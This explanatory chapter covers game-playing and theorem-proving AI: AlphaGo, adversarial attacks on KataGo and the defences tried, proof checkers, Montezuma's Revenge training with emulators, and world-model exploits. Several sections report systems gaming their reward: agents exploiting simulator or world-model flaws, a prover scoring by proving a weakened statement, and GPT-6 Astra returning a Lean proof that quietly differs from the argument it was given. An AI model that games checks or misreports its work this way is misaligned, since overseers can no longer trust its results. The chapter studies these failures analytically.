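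In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search all the possibilities.

### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that began by imitating human players. Its first network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it chose the human's move 57 per cent of the time.

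A copy of this clone then improved by self-play, in which it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because a network that plays only its latest version can overfit to it. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves of a won game more likely and those of a lost game less likely. This also reinforces bad moves in won games, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins.

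The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the clone, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network used no search.

Part of that lead over the clone may come from the voting effect seen in chess models trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a single move, much as a lower sampling temperature does. If the clone sampled its moves from its learned probabilities, it would have made occasional errors that a lower temperature could have prevented without self-play. The result against Pachi does not depend on how the clone chose its moves.

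The next stage was a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. When Silver and colleagues trained one on the human games, it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the improved network play 30 million games against itself, which gave them far more independent games than the human records contained, and took one position from each. Trained on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer memorising.

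Finally, AlphaGo used these networks to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N),

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability that the clone gives it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the clone gives one move 40 per cent and another 10 per cent. With c = 1, their bonuses start at 0.4 and 0.1. After nine visits to the first move its bonus is only 0.04, so the search turns to the other unless the first has clearly better results. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast game played out to the end. After many simulations, it plays the move it has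 visited most.

The version that averaged both kinds of evaluation won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that used only one. The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil.

The human games still mattered in the finished program. The clone guided the search better than the stronger self-play network did, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. But the self-play network produced the better value network.

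### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games altogether. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it started from random play and knew only the rules. A single network produces both the move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. In each position of a self-play game, a search of 1,600 simulations turns p into better probabilities, π. Training then minimises

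(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

where z is the actual result and the sum runs over the possible moves (the full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights). If the network gives a move 10 per cent and the search raises it to 60, training pushes the network towards 60, and the next search starts from a better guess. This is a kind of imitation in which the demonstrator is the same network with the help of search, so the demonstrator improves along with the learner.

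After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That result exaggerates the effect of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test on fixed data, two changes to the design each added about 600 rating points.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting the moves and results of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used essentially the same algorithm and design but had human data and some hand-made inputs. Master had beaten leading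 professionals 60–0 in online games, so the improvement over human play also held against human players.

Most of the final strength depended on search. The 40-day network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and came to prefer some that were new to professionals. But it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. A program can evidently become strong before it learns something that people find simple.

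### Opponents that self-play did not prepare for

The rules of Go are the same in training and in a tournament, but the opponents differ. In self-play, the program plays only against a copy of itself. If neither side steers towards a certain kind of position, the training games will contain few examples of it, and the program may misjudge it. The flight researchers had the same problem with good pilots, whose recordings contained few recoveries.

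In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for such positions in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned by self-play. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. They needed to be able to run KataGo, but not to inspect its weights.

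One adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with, a few enemy stones inside its territory stopped that territory from counting. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule against early passing, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

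They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

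This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

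People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

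Other strong programs share KataGo's weakness. Players have used the ring strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Without further training, the automated adversary won much less often against new programs, beating Leela Zero in 6.1 per cent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 per cent.

### How far the defences helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with the ring trap under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods,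 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The table shows how often adversaries using some form of the ring trap won after training against each program.

| Program | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| With ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
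| With ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| With ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| With ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table does not show which defences are stronger. The rise from 27 to 56 per cent, for example, does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat between December 2023 and May 2024. The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, and later versions may be more robust.

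The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier adversaries. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. KataGo could easily be trained to resist a known attack, but it did not generalise from one version of the ring to the next, although the versions look much alike to a human player.

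Training against the ring trap also left other weaknesses in place. Another adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps by getting it to give away two stones needlessly. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that this strategy, unlike the ring, is hard for people to learn.

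The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional network was probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, but did not test this.

KataGo has a real advantage over people in ordinary games, but not against every opponent. Its average win rate against players who are just trying to play well is a poor guide to its results against someone who has studied its mistakes.

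### Proof checkers

Unlike a Go program, a program that proves theorems has no opponent who can lead it into unfamiliar situations. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. In training, a model writes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the accepted ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned this way.

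A weakness like KataGo's does less damage in mathematical proof than in Go, where a program has to cope with whatever position its opponent chooses. A proof system can fail a thousand times and still succeed if the checker accepts its next attempt. Keeping the best of many attempts is usually risky because luck can inflate the best score. An accepted proof is not a noisy measurement, so earlier failures don't affect its validity.

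### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must remain smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it need not. The proof, announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), constructs a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force. The vortex stretches as it spirals inwards, and its velocity grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. This is one of the outcomes that the official problem statement accepts as a solution.

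About 10,000 AI agents worked on the successful attempt at once, and they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. People helped by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moving more agents to it after a success with the related Euler equations, and arranging for the groups to share their most useful ideas. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

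No human proof of this theorem existed for the agents to copy. Their model had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and the agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, but the result went beyond those examples.

How far the proofs go beyond the model's training data is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he put all the project's drafts into Codex, asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions, and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised usage data from the sessions contributed to training. It considers this unlikely and says its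 proofs differ significantly from the pair's. By OpenAI's account, the pair had at that point solved a version of the Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes. If so, their drafts might have supplied useful ideas but not the finished proof.

OpenAI has published little about the model's training and has not disclosed the method, including whether the model practised against a proof checker. Training began on 28 August and was still under way when the company announced the proof, and the agents switched to a further trained version partway through. The result is good evidence that an AI system can go beyond existing proofs, but not that training against a checker made this possible, because Lean's documented role came after the discovery.

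### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker does not verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They ask for a proof that, for every number N, there are primes p and q greater than N that differ by at most 2, but forget to require that p and q be different. Any prime above N can then serve as both p and q, so the statement reduces to the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. A system that earns a point for each accepted proof would soon find this shortcut, and the checker would correctly accept its proof, even though the theorem proved is not the one the person wanted. Software tests have a similar weakness, since a program can pass them without doing what its users need.

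The formal and written versions of a proof can also differ when the main theorem is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean's acceptance therefore confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

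Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the written Navier–Stokes proof requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it delivers. The closest Lean version requires five more, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that mathematicians still need to review the written argument, which is the version most people will learn from.

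Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limits full automation, but a person can still check a particular theorem. To trust a checked result, a mathematician needs to compare the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, with the intended ones.

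## Montezuma's Revenge learned from one demonstration

An emulator is a program that runs a console's original games on another computer. For a policy that plays Atari games, it is close to the real task, as a computerised board is for a Go program. But it also lets researchers save the exact state of a game, reload it as often as they like, and repeat the same button presses with exactly the same result, which a console player can't do. In 2018, two teams used these capabilities to set records in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which T-REX later scored nothing. Their results led to a dispute about how far a program may rely on its simulator.

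### Why random play fails

The player guides an explorer through a labyrinth, collecting keys and treasure while avoiding traps and enemies. The first level has 24 rooms. The first reward is a key in the starting room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder.

A reinforcement learner starts with mostly random actions, which almost never earn points in this game. To reach the key, it must pass five obstacles, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each one. If each chance were one in ten, it would pass all five once in 100,000 tries. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, put the actual rate at about one reward in half a million random steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN still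 scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

### Learning backwards

Salimans and Chen recorded a single game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They were novices, but with this help they scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Expert players report scores more than ten times as high without such a tool. Training then worked through the recording from back to front:

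1. Load a saved state from near the end of the recording.
2. Let the agent play on from there, using reinforcement learning to raise its game score.
3. When at least 20 per cent of attempts equal or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on, move the starting point slightly earlier.
4. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

In the first room, for example, the agent starts in front of the key and needs only one jump. Later it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. Each time, it only has to learn a short new stretch to reach a place from which it already knows how to succeed.

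The recording supplies starting points and a score to match. The training never rewards the agent for copying the demonstrator's moves, so the agent can find a better route.

Salimans and Chen use a toy problem to show how much this reduces searching. At each step along a cliff, an agent can either move forward or step over the edge, and it earns a reward only at the far end. If the cliff is 20 steps long, an agent that acts at random will reach the end about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰).

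An agent that starts one step from the end needs about two attempts to find the right action. It then starts two steps from the end, where only one action is new, and again needs about two attempts. All 20 stages therefore take about 40 attempts. The attempts get longer as the starting point moves back, so the total number of steps grows with the square of the cliff's length. If the agent remembers each correct action after finding it once, it takes about 230 steps, compared with about two million for random play from the beginning.

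The real game was much harder than this because the agent could rarely return to exactly the state in the recording and had to cope with similar ones. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames. The method failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, the notes published with the code, reports that even on Montezuma's Revenge some runs never succeeded, and the one that did needed a restart from a checkpoint halfway through. The reported score therefore comes from one successful run and is weak evidence of what a typical run would achieve.

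### The diamonds and the reappearing key

The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, beating the demonstration by 3,000 points, or about 4 per cent. It mostly followed the demonstrator's route but picked up more diamonds. It also collected a key that had reappeared, which let it continue differently from the demonstrator.

The researchers give two conflicting explanations for this key. In the notes published with the code, they write that the agent exploited "a flaw in the emulator". In the paper, they call the key's return "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explain that enough time had passed for it to reappear. If the emulator was at fault, this part of the improvement came from exploiting the simulator. If the game itself brings the key back, the same trick should work on an Atari console.

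The paper's explanation seems more likely. An emulator runs the original game's code, and a key that returns after a set time looks more like a rule in that code than an error in imitating the hardware. But Salimans and Chen report no test on a console, so this remains unconfirmed.

It is also unclear how many points the key was worth, because Salimans and Chen give no figure and it can't be worked out from the 3,000-point margin. A key opens only one door, as *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) explains, so a spare key can save a detour or give access to more treasure. Without the key, the agent might have lost only a few points, or it might have scored less than the demonstrator.

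### Sticky actions and memorised games

The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that most researchers use to train agents on Atari games, was originally deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same starting point always produced the same game. A program could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses, without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with a program called the Brute, which searches for a high-scoring sequence and replays it.

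The same paper proposes sticky actions as a remedy. At each frame, the emulator has a fixed chance, usually 25 per cent, of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. The effect is like pressing a button slightly late or holding it slightly too long. If a memorised sequence depends on 20 new button presses, each at exactly the right frame, the chance that all of them register on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. After a late jump, a policy that responds to the screen can adjust its next actions, which a fixed sequence cannot do.

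An older and milder test makes the player wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, before starting. This changes the positions of moving hazards, so a fixed sequence of actions usually fails. But everything after the wait is still deterministic.

Salimans and Chen's agent passed the milder test, equalling or beating the demonstration's score in most games, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions. However, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000 with sticky actions, and to 8,400 when 1 per cent of its actions were random. At 15 decisions per second, a common rate in Atari research, that would mean one random action about every seven seconds.

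These scores were still the best published under such conditions at the time. Salimans and Chen add that the same disturbances also lower human scores considerably, though less than the agent's. But the agent outscored its demonstrator only when play was nearly undisturbed. The demonstrators had also avoided disturbances, by rewinding their mistakes, so the recording contained few examples of how to recover.

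### Go-Explore

In November 2018, a team at Uber announced much higher scores without any human demonstration. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that first searches for a good route and then trains a policy to follow it reliably.

The search keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, reloads that saved state in the emulator, takes random actions for a short time and saves any new situations it finds. Because it reloads saved states, it never has to repeat the difficult journey to a distant room before exploring beyond it. To keep the archive manageable, the program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats situations with identical images as one.

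The program produces a list of button presses that works only in the deterministic game. The team therefore trained a neural network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, using the program's own best games as demonstrations. The full paper, *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), reports that only 40 per cent of attempts to learn from a single demonstration succeeded. When the team trained on ten demonstrations at once, all five attempts succeeded.

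Critics made two objections to the announcement. First, the team had tested its method with only the random wait, yet compared its scores with those of a method tested with sticky actions. Second, training by reloading states and relying on exact repetition avoided much of the difficulty that had made the game a useful benchmark, so critics thought the team had solved an easier problem.

Stanley and Clune replied in December that they had not known of the shift to sticky actions, and agreed that the finished policy should face randomness. They tested their existing networks with sticky actions, then trained new ones with them. The table gives average scores. In the versions with game knowledge, the search used the explorer's location, the level it had reached and the keys it held, but the final networks still received only the screen as input.

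| Go-Explore policies | Without game knowledge | With game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018, tested with a random wait | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| The same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Retrained with sticky actions, December 2018 | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| 2019 paper, sticky actions and random wait | 43,763 | 666,474 |

The critics were right that the announced scores depended heavily on undisturbed play. With sticky actions, the policies with game knowledge lost about 85 per cent of their score. But further training more than made up the loss, so a route found in a deterministic game could still lead to a robust policy. For the 2019 scores, the team also retested each run's best network, so selecting networks that had scored well by chance did not inflate the results.

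Stanley and Clune answered the second objection by arguing that many real problems come with a simulator, and that someone who wants a reliable rescue robot has no reason to care whether its early training was deterministic. They proposed separate benchmarks for methods that face randomness only in testing and methods that also face it in training, and limited their claims to the first kind.

Sticky actions can make a large difference. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Trained on this reward alone, the agent explored the deterministic game well but stopped making progress once the game had sticky actions. A modified version that separates unpredictable noise from things the agent can learn explored most of the rooms with and without sticky actions.

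*First return, then explore* (2020), the team's later paper, tests Go-Explore with both sticky actions and random waits. It also introduces a version that trains a policy to return to promising situations, so the search no longer needs to reload them.

### Better than the program's own demonstrations

Go-Explore's policies beat their demonstrations by far more than Salimans and Chen's agent beat its demonstration. In the version with game knowledge, the demonstrations scored between 35,200 and 51,900, while the trained policies averaged 666,474. One policy, playing without a time limit, completed 1,441 levels and scored just over 18 million, compared with a human record of 1,219,200.

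Part of this gap comes from how the team prepared the recordings. They cut each one off at the end of the third level but let the policies keep playing. The later levels are nearly identical to the third, so a policy that could reliably complete the third level could keep repeating what it had learned. Salimans and Chen's human demonstration scored more points than these recordings but never completed the third level. Ecoffet and colleagues think this is why Salimans and Chen's agent did not go further.

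The comparison in Pitfall has a similar problem. The policies averaged 59,494 points and the best demonstration scored 45,643, but the team had cut the demonstrations to half the length of a full game because longer ones were too hard to learn from. The full-length games found by the search averaged 70,264, more than the policies, although the search had the advantage of a deterministic game.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) shows that this approach does not need determinism. Its search keeps sticky actions on throughout but still reloads saved states, cloning the most promising games and dropping those in which the explorer dies. The demonstrations it found in Montezuma's Revenge averaged 98,249 points, and policies trained backwards from them averaged 196,312. The later version of Go-Explore, also without game knowledge, had reached 43,791.

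### Fair use of an emulator

Whether reloading is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the aim is a policy that plays Montezuma's Revenge well, researchers can train it however they like, as long as they test the finished policy on whole games, without reloading and with some randomness. By that standard, the later Go-Explore results are sound.

A score is weaker evidence about how a method would learn without a simulator, because nobody can return a real robot and its surroundings to an exact earlier state. Some researchers therefore compare only agents that learn from one continuous stream of play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports the best results of this kind on ten difficult Atari games, with some of the largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge. Its agent learns longer manoeuvres, such as crossing a room, and can choose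 either one of these or a single button press.

A deterministic search can also lead training towards the wrong solution. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a busy motorway. If the traffic is identical in every attempt, the search will find a route straight across through a gap. This is quicker than using a footbridge, so all the best demonstrations may take the dangerous route. Once the traffic varies, further training cannot make that route safe. Including slower demonstrations that use the bridge would help, but the search has to keep them.

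A different problem arises when the game itself contains a mistake. Go-Explore found that a sequence of moves keeps the explorer in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points each continue to appear. Of the 57 runs without game knowledge that completed the first level, 51 used this trick in their highest-scoring game. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a list of the game's quirks, describes the trick as something players can do, so it probably isn't an emulator error.

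Ecoffet and colleagues nevertheless removed these games before training their policies, because a score earned by collecting gems in one room forever does not measure exploration. Mhammedi and Cohan similarly discard any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. A trick that works in the real game can therefore still make the score a poor measure of the skill researchers want to test.

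Sticky actions would not expose the treasure-room trick or an emulator fault, because they disturb the timing of the player's moves but leave the game's rules and the emulator's errors unchanged. To find either one, researchers have to examine how the policy earns its points. To learn whether the emulator is responsible, they have to repeat the trick on a real console.

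## Agents trained inside a learned model of a game

Many tasks have no emulator, but there may be recordings of them. A neural network can learn from the recordings to predict what follows each action, and a policy can then train on those predictions. Researchers call such a network a world model. It infers the rules from examples, so it has more errors for a policy to exploit than an emulator does.

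### Learning Doom from random play

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy this way for VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The player moves left and right to avoid fireballs that monsters launch from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

The training data was 10,000 recorded games of Doom, played by a program that moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the current numbers, the player's move and its memory of the game so far. The second network could then generate a whole game without running Doom, by taking its own predictions as input.

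The policy, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the controller, had only 1,088 weights, 64 for the numbers in the compressed picture and 1,024 for those in the second network's memory. It multiplied each number by its weight, added up the results, and moved left, moved right or stood still depending on the total. The training procedure tried 64 sets of weights at a time and scored each set by its average survival over 16 imagined games. It then drew new sets from around the best ones.

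The controller never trained in the actual game. Its best version survived there for an average of 1,092 steps (about 31 seconds) over 100 test games, compared with 210 steps (6 seconds) for random play.

A policy trained to imitate the random player would only have learned to move at random. But a random player sometimes steps out of a fireball's path and sometimes into it, so the recordings included the results of both. The world model let the controller try long sequences of moves that no recording contained, and the survival score showed which ones were good.

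Random recordings would not be enough for a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never gets past the first room. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a cycle in which the controller plays the actual game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains in the improved model.

### Movements that stopped the monsters from firing

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. Sometimes a fireball began to form and the controller's movement made it vanish, which no movement does in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the model's memory, which is like giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. This made it easier to find movements that made the model predict falsely.

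To remedy this, they made the model more random. At each step, the second network gives probabilities for several possible continuations, and the simulator draws one. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is, much as it does for a chess model's moves. If the network gives a monster a 5 per cent chance of firing, the usual temperature formula lowers that chance to about 0.3 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and to practically zero at 0.1, and raises it to about 7 per cent at 1.15.

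The table shows the average number of steps survived by controllers trained at five temperatures, with standard deviations between games.

| Temperature in training | Imagined score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
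| Best earlier result on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Unlike the exploit, this failure did not require the controller to find a trick. The controller trained in a game without danger, learned nothing about dodging, and did slightly worse than random play in the actual game. It is unclear from the scores alone which of the two failures caused the equally poor result at 0.50.

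Raising the temperature addressed both problems. Fireballs appeared, so the controller had to learn to avoid them. The model's response to the same movement also varied, so a precise trick no longer worked reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, with erratic fireballs and occasional deaths for no visible reason, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less from it. Domain randomization similarly varies a simulator's physical settings to train robots.

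Anyone choosing a temperature by the imagined scores would have picked 0.10, which had the lowest actual score. The researchers needed tests in the actual game to find the best setting, so its score of 1,092 is the highest of five results and may be slightly inflated. The 224-step lead over the controller trained at 1.00 is about three times the standard error, so luck in the test games probably doesn't explain it. But the table gives only one result per temperature, so luck in training could still explain some of the difference.

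### How far ahead a flawed model is reliable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why such problems are hard to avoid. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. For tasks with a finite number of situations and actions, it proves that a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real task does or rates them all the same. This holds even if the comparison includes only policies close to the best.

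Some of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a condition that rules out large ones. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points. Let δ be the model's largest error, in any situation, in the probability of what happens next. The model and the real task cannot then rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε points, if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ),

where γ is the discount factor from the maze example. The left side is roughly the number of future steps that count towards a decision. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the learner can safely look about 10 steps ahead. To look 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, it would need a model with a hundredth of the error.

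This is a worst-case guarantee, and many models will do better. It is also hard to apply because δ includes the model's errors in situations that no recording covers.

### Short rollouts and model ensembles

One defence is to keep each imagined run, or rollout, short. The simulator starts from a real recorded situation, the policy acts for a few imagined steps, and a learned estimate of the remaining return stands in for the rest of the task. If each prediction has a 2 per cent chance of going badly wrong, about 90 per cent of five-step rollouts will contain no bad error, compared with 13 per cent of 100-step rollouts. Starting from many recorded situations still lets the policy practise every part of the task that the recordings cover. However, the estimate of the remaining return can also be wrong, and a short rollout gives the policy less chance to discover a long new strategy.

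Another defence is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little, so the training procedure can subtract a penalty for disagreement. In this invented example, five models predict how many more steps a Doom player will survive after each of two movements.

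| Movement | Five predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dodge | 270, 280, 290, 300, 310 | 290 | 14 | 276 |
| Strange movement | 150, 170, 180, 200, 900 | 320 | 290 | 30 |

A controller trained only in the fifth model would choose the strange movement, and so would one trained on the average of the five predictions. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average makes the familiar dodge the better choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a stricter method, MOReL, which sends the policy into a dead-end state whenever a prediction is too uncertain. Both methods use the same pessimism as offline reinforcement learning.

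An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its models share. If the recordings contained no fireballs, all five models would confidently predict a safe game.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Minecraft is much harder to model. Players explore a randomly generated world made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. To get a diamond, a player needs wood for a first pickaxe, stone for a better one, and iron for one that can mine diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced an earlier agent that found diamonds without human data. That agent practised in the actual game for up to 100 million steps, so new experience could correct its world model's errors.

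Dreamer 4, described in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned from a fixed collection of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and did not practise in the actual game. First, a network learned a world model by predicting the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. The same network then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for tasks such as mining iron. Finally, reinforcement learning improved the policy inside the world model.

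Several parts of this design make exploitation less likely. Each rollout starts from recorded play, and a learned estimate covers the rewards after it ends. A penalty keeps the policy close to the clone. The researchers also trained the world model on a representative sample of the recordings, because training it on the successful stretches selected for cloning could have made its predictions too optimistic. Policy training uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. The researchers chose this to balance the different tasks, but it also means that a wildly inflated imagined reward counts no more than a slightly inflated one.

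The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games of actual Minecraft, each starting with no items in a random world. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. The agents in the table followed a fixed list of subtasks. All four learned from the contractors' recordings, but the second started from Gemma 3, a model already trained on images and text.

| Item | Clone from scratch | Clone based on Gemma 3 | Clone based on the world model | Dreamer 4 |
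|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
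| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
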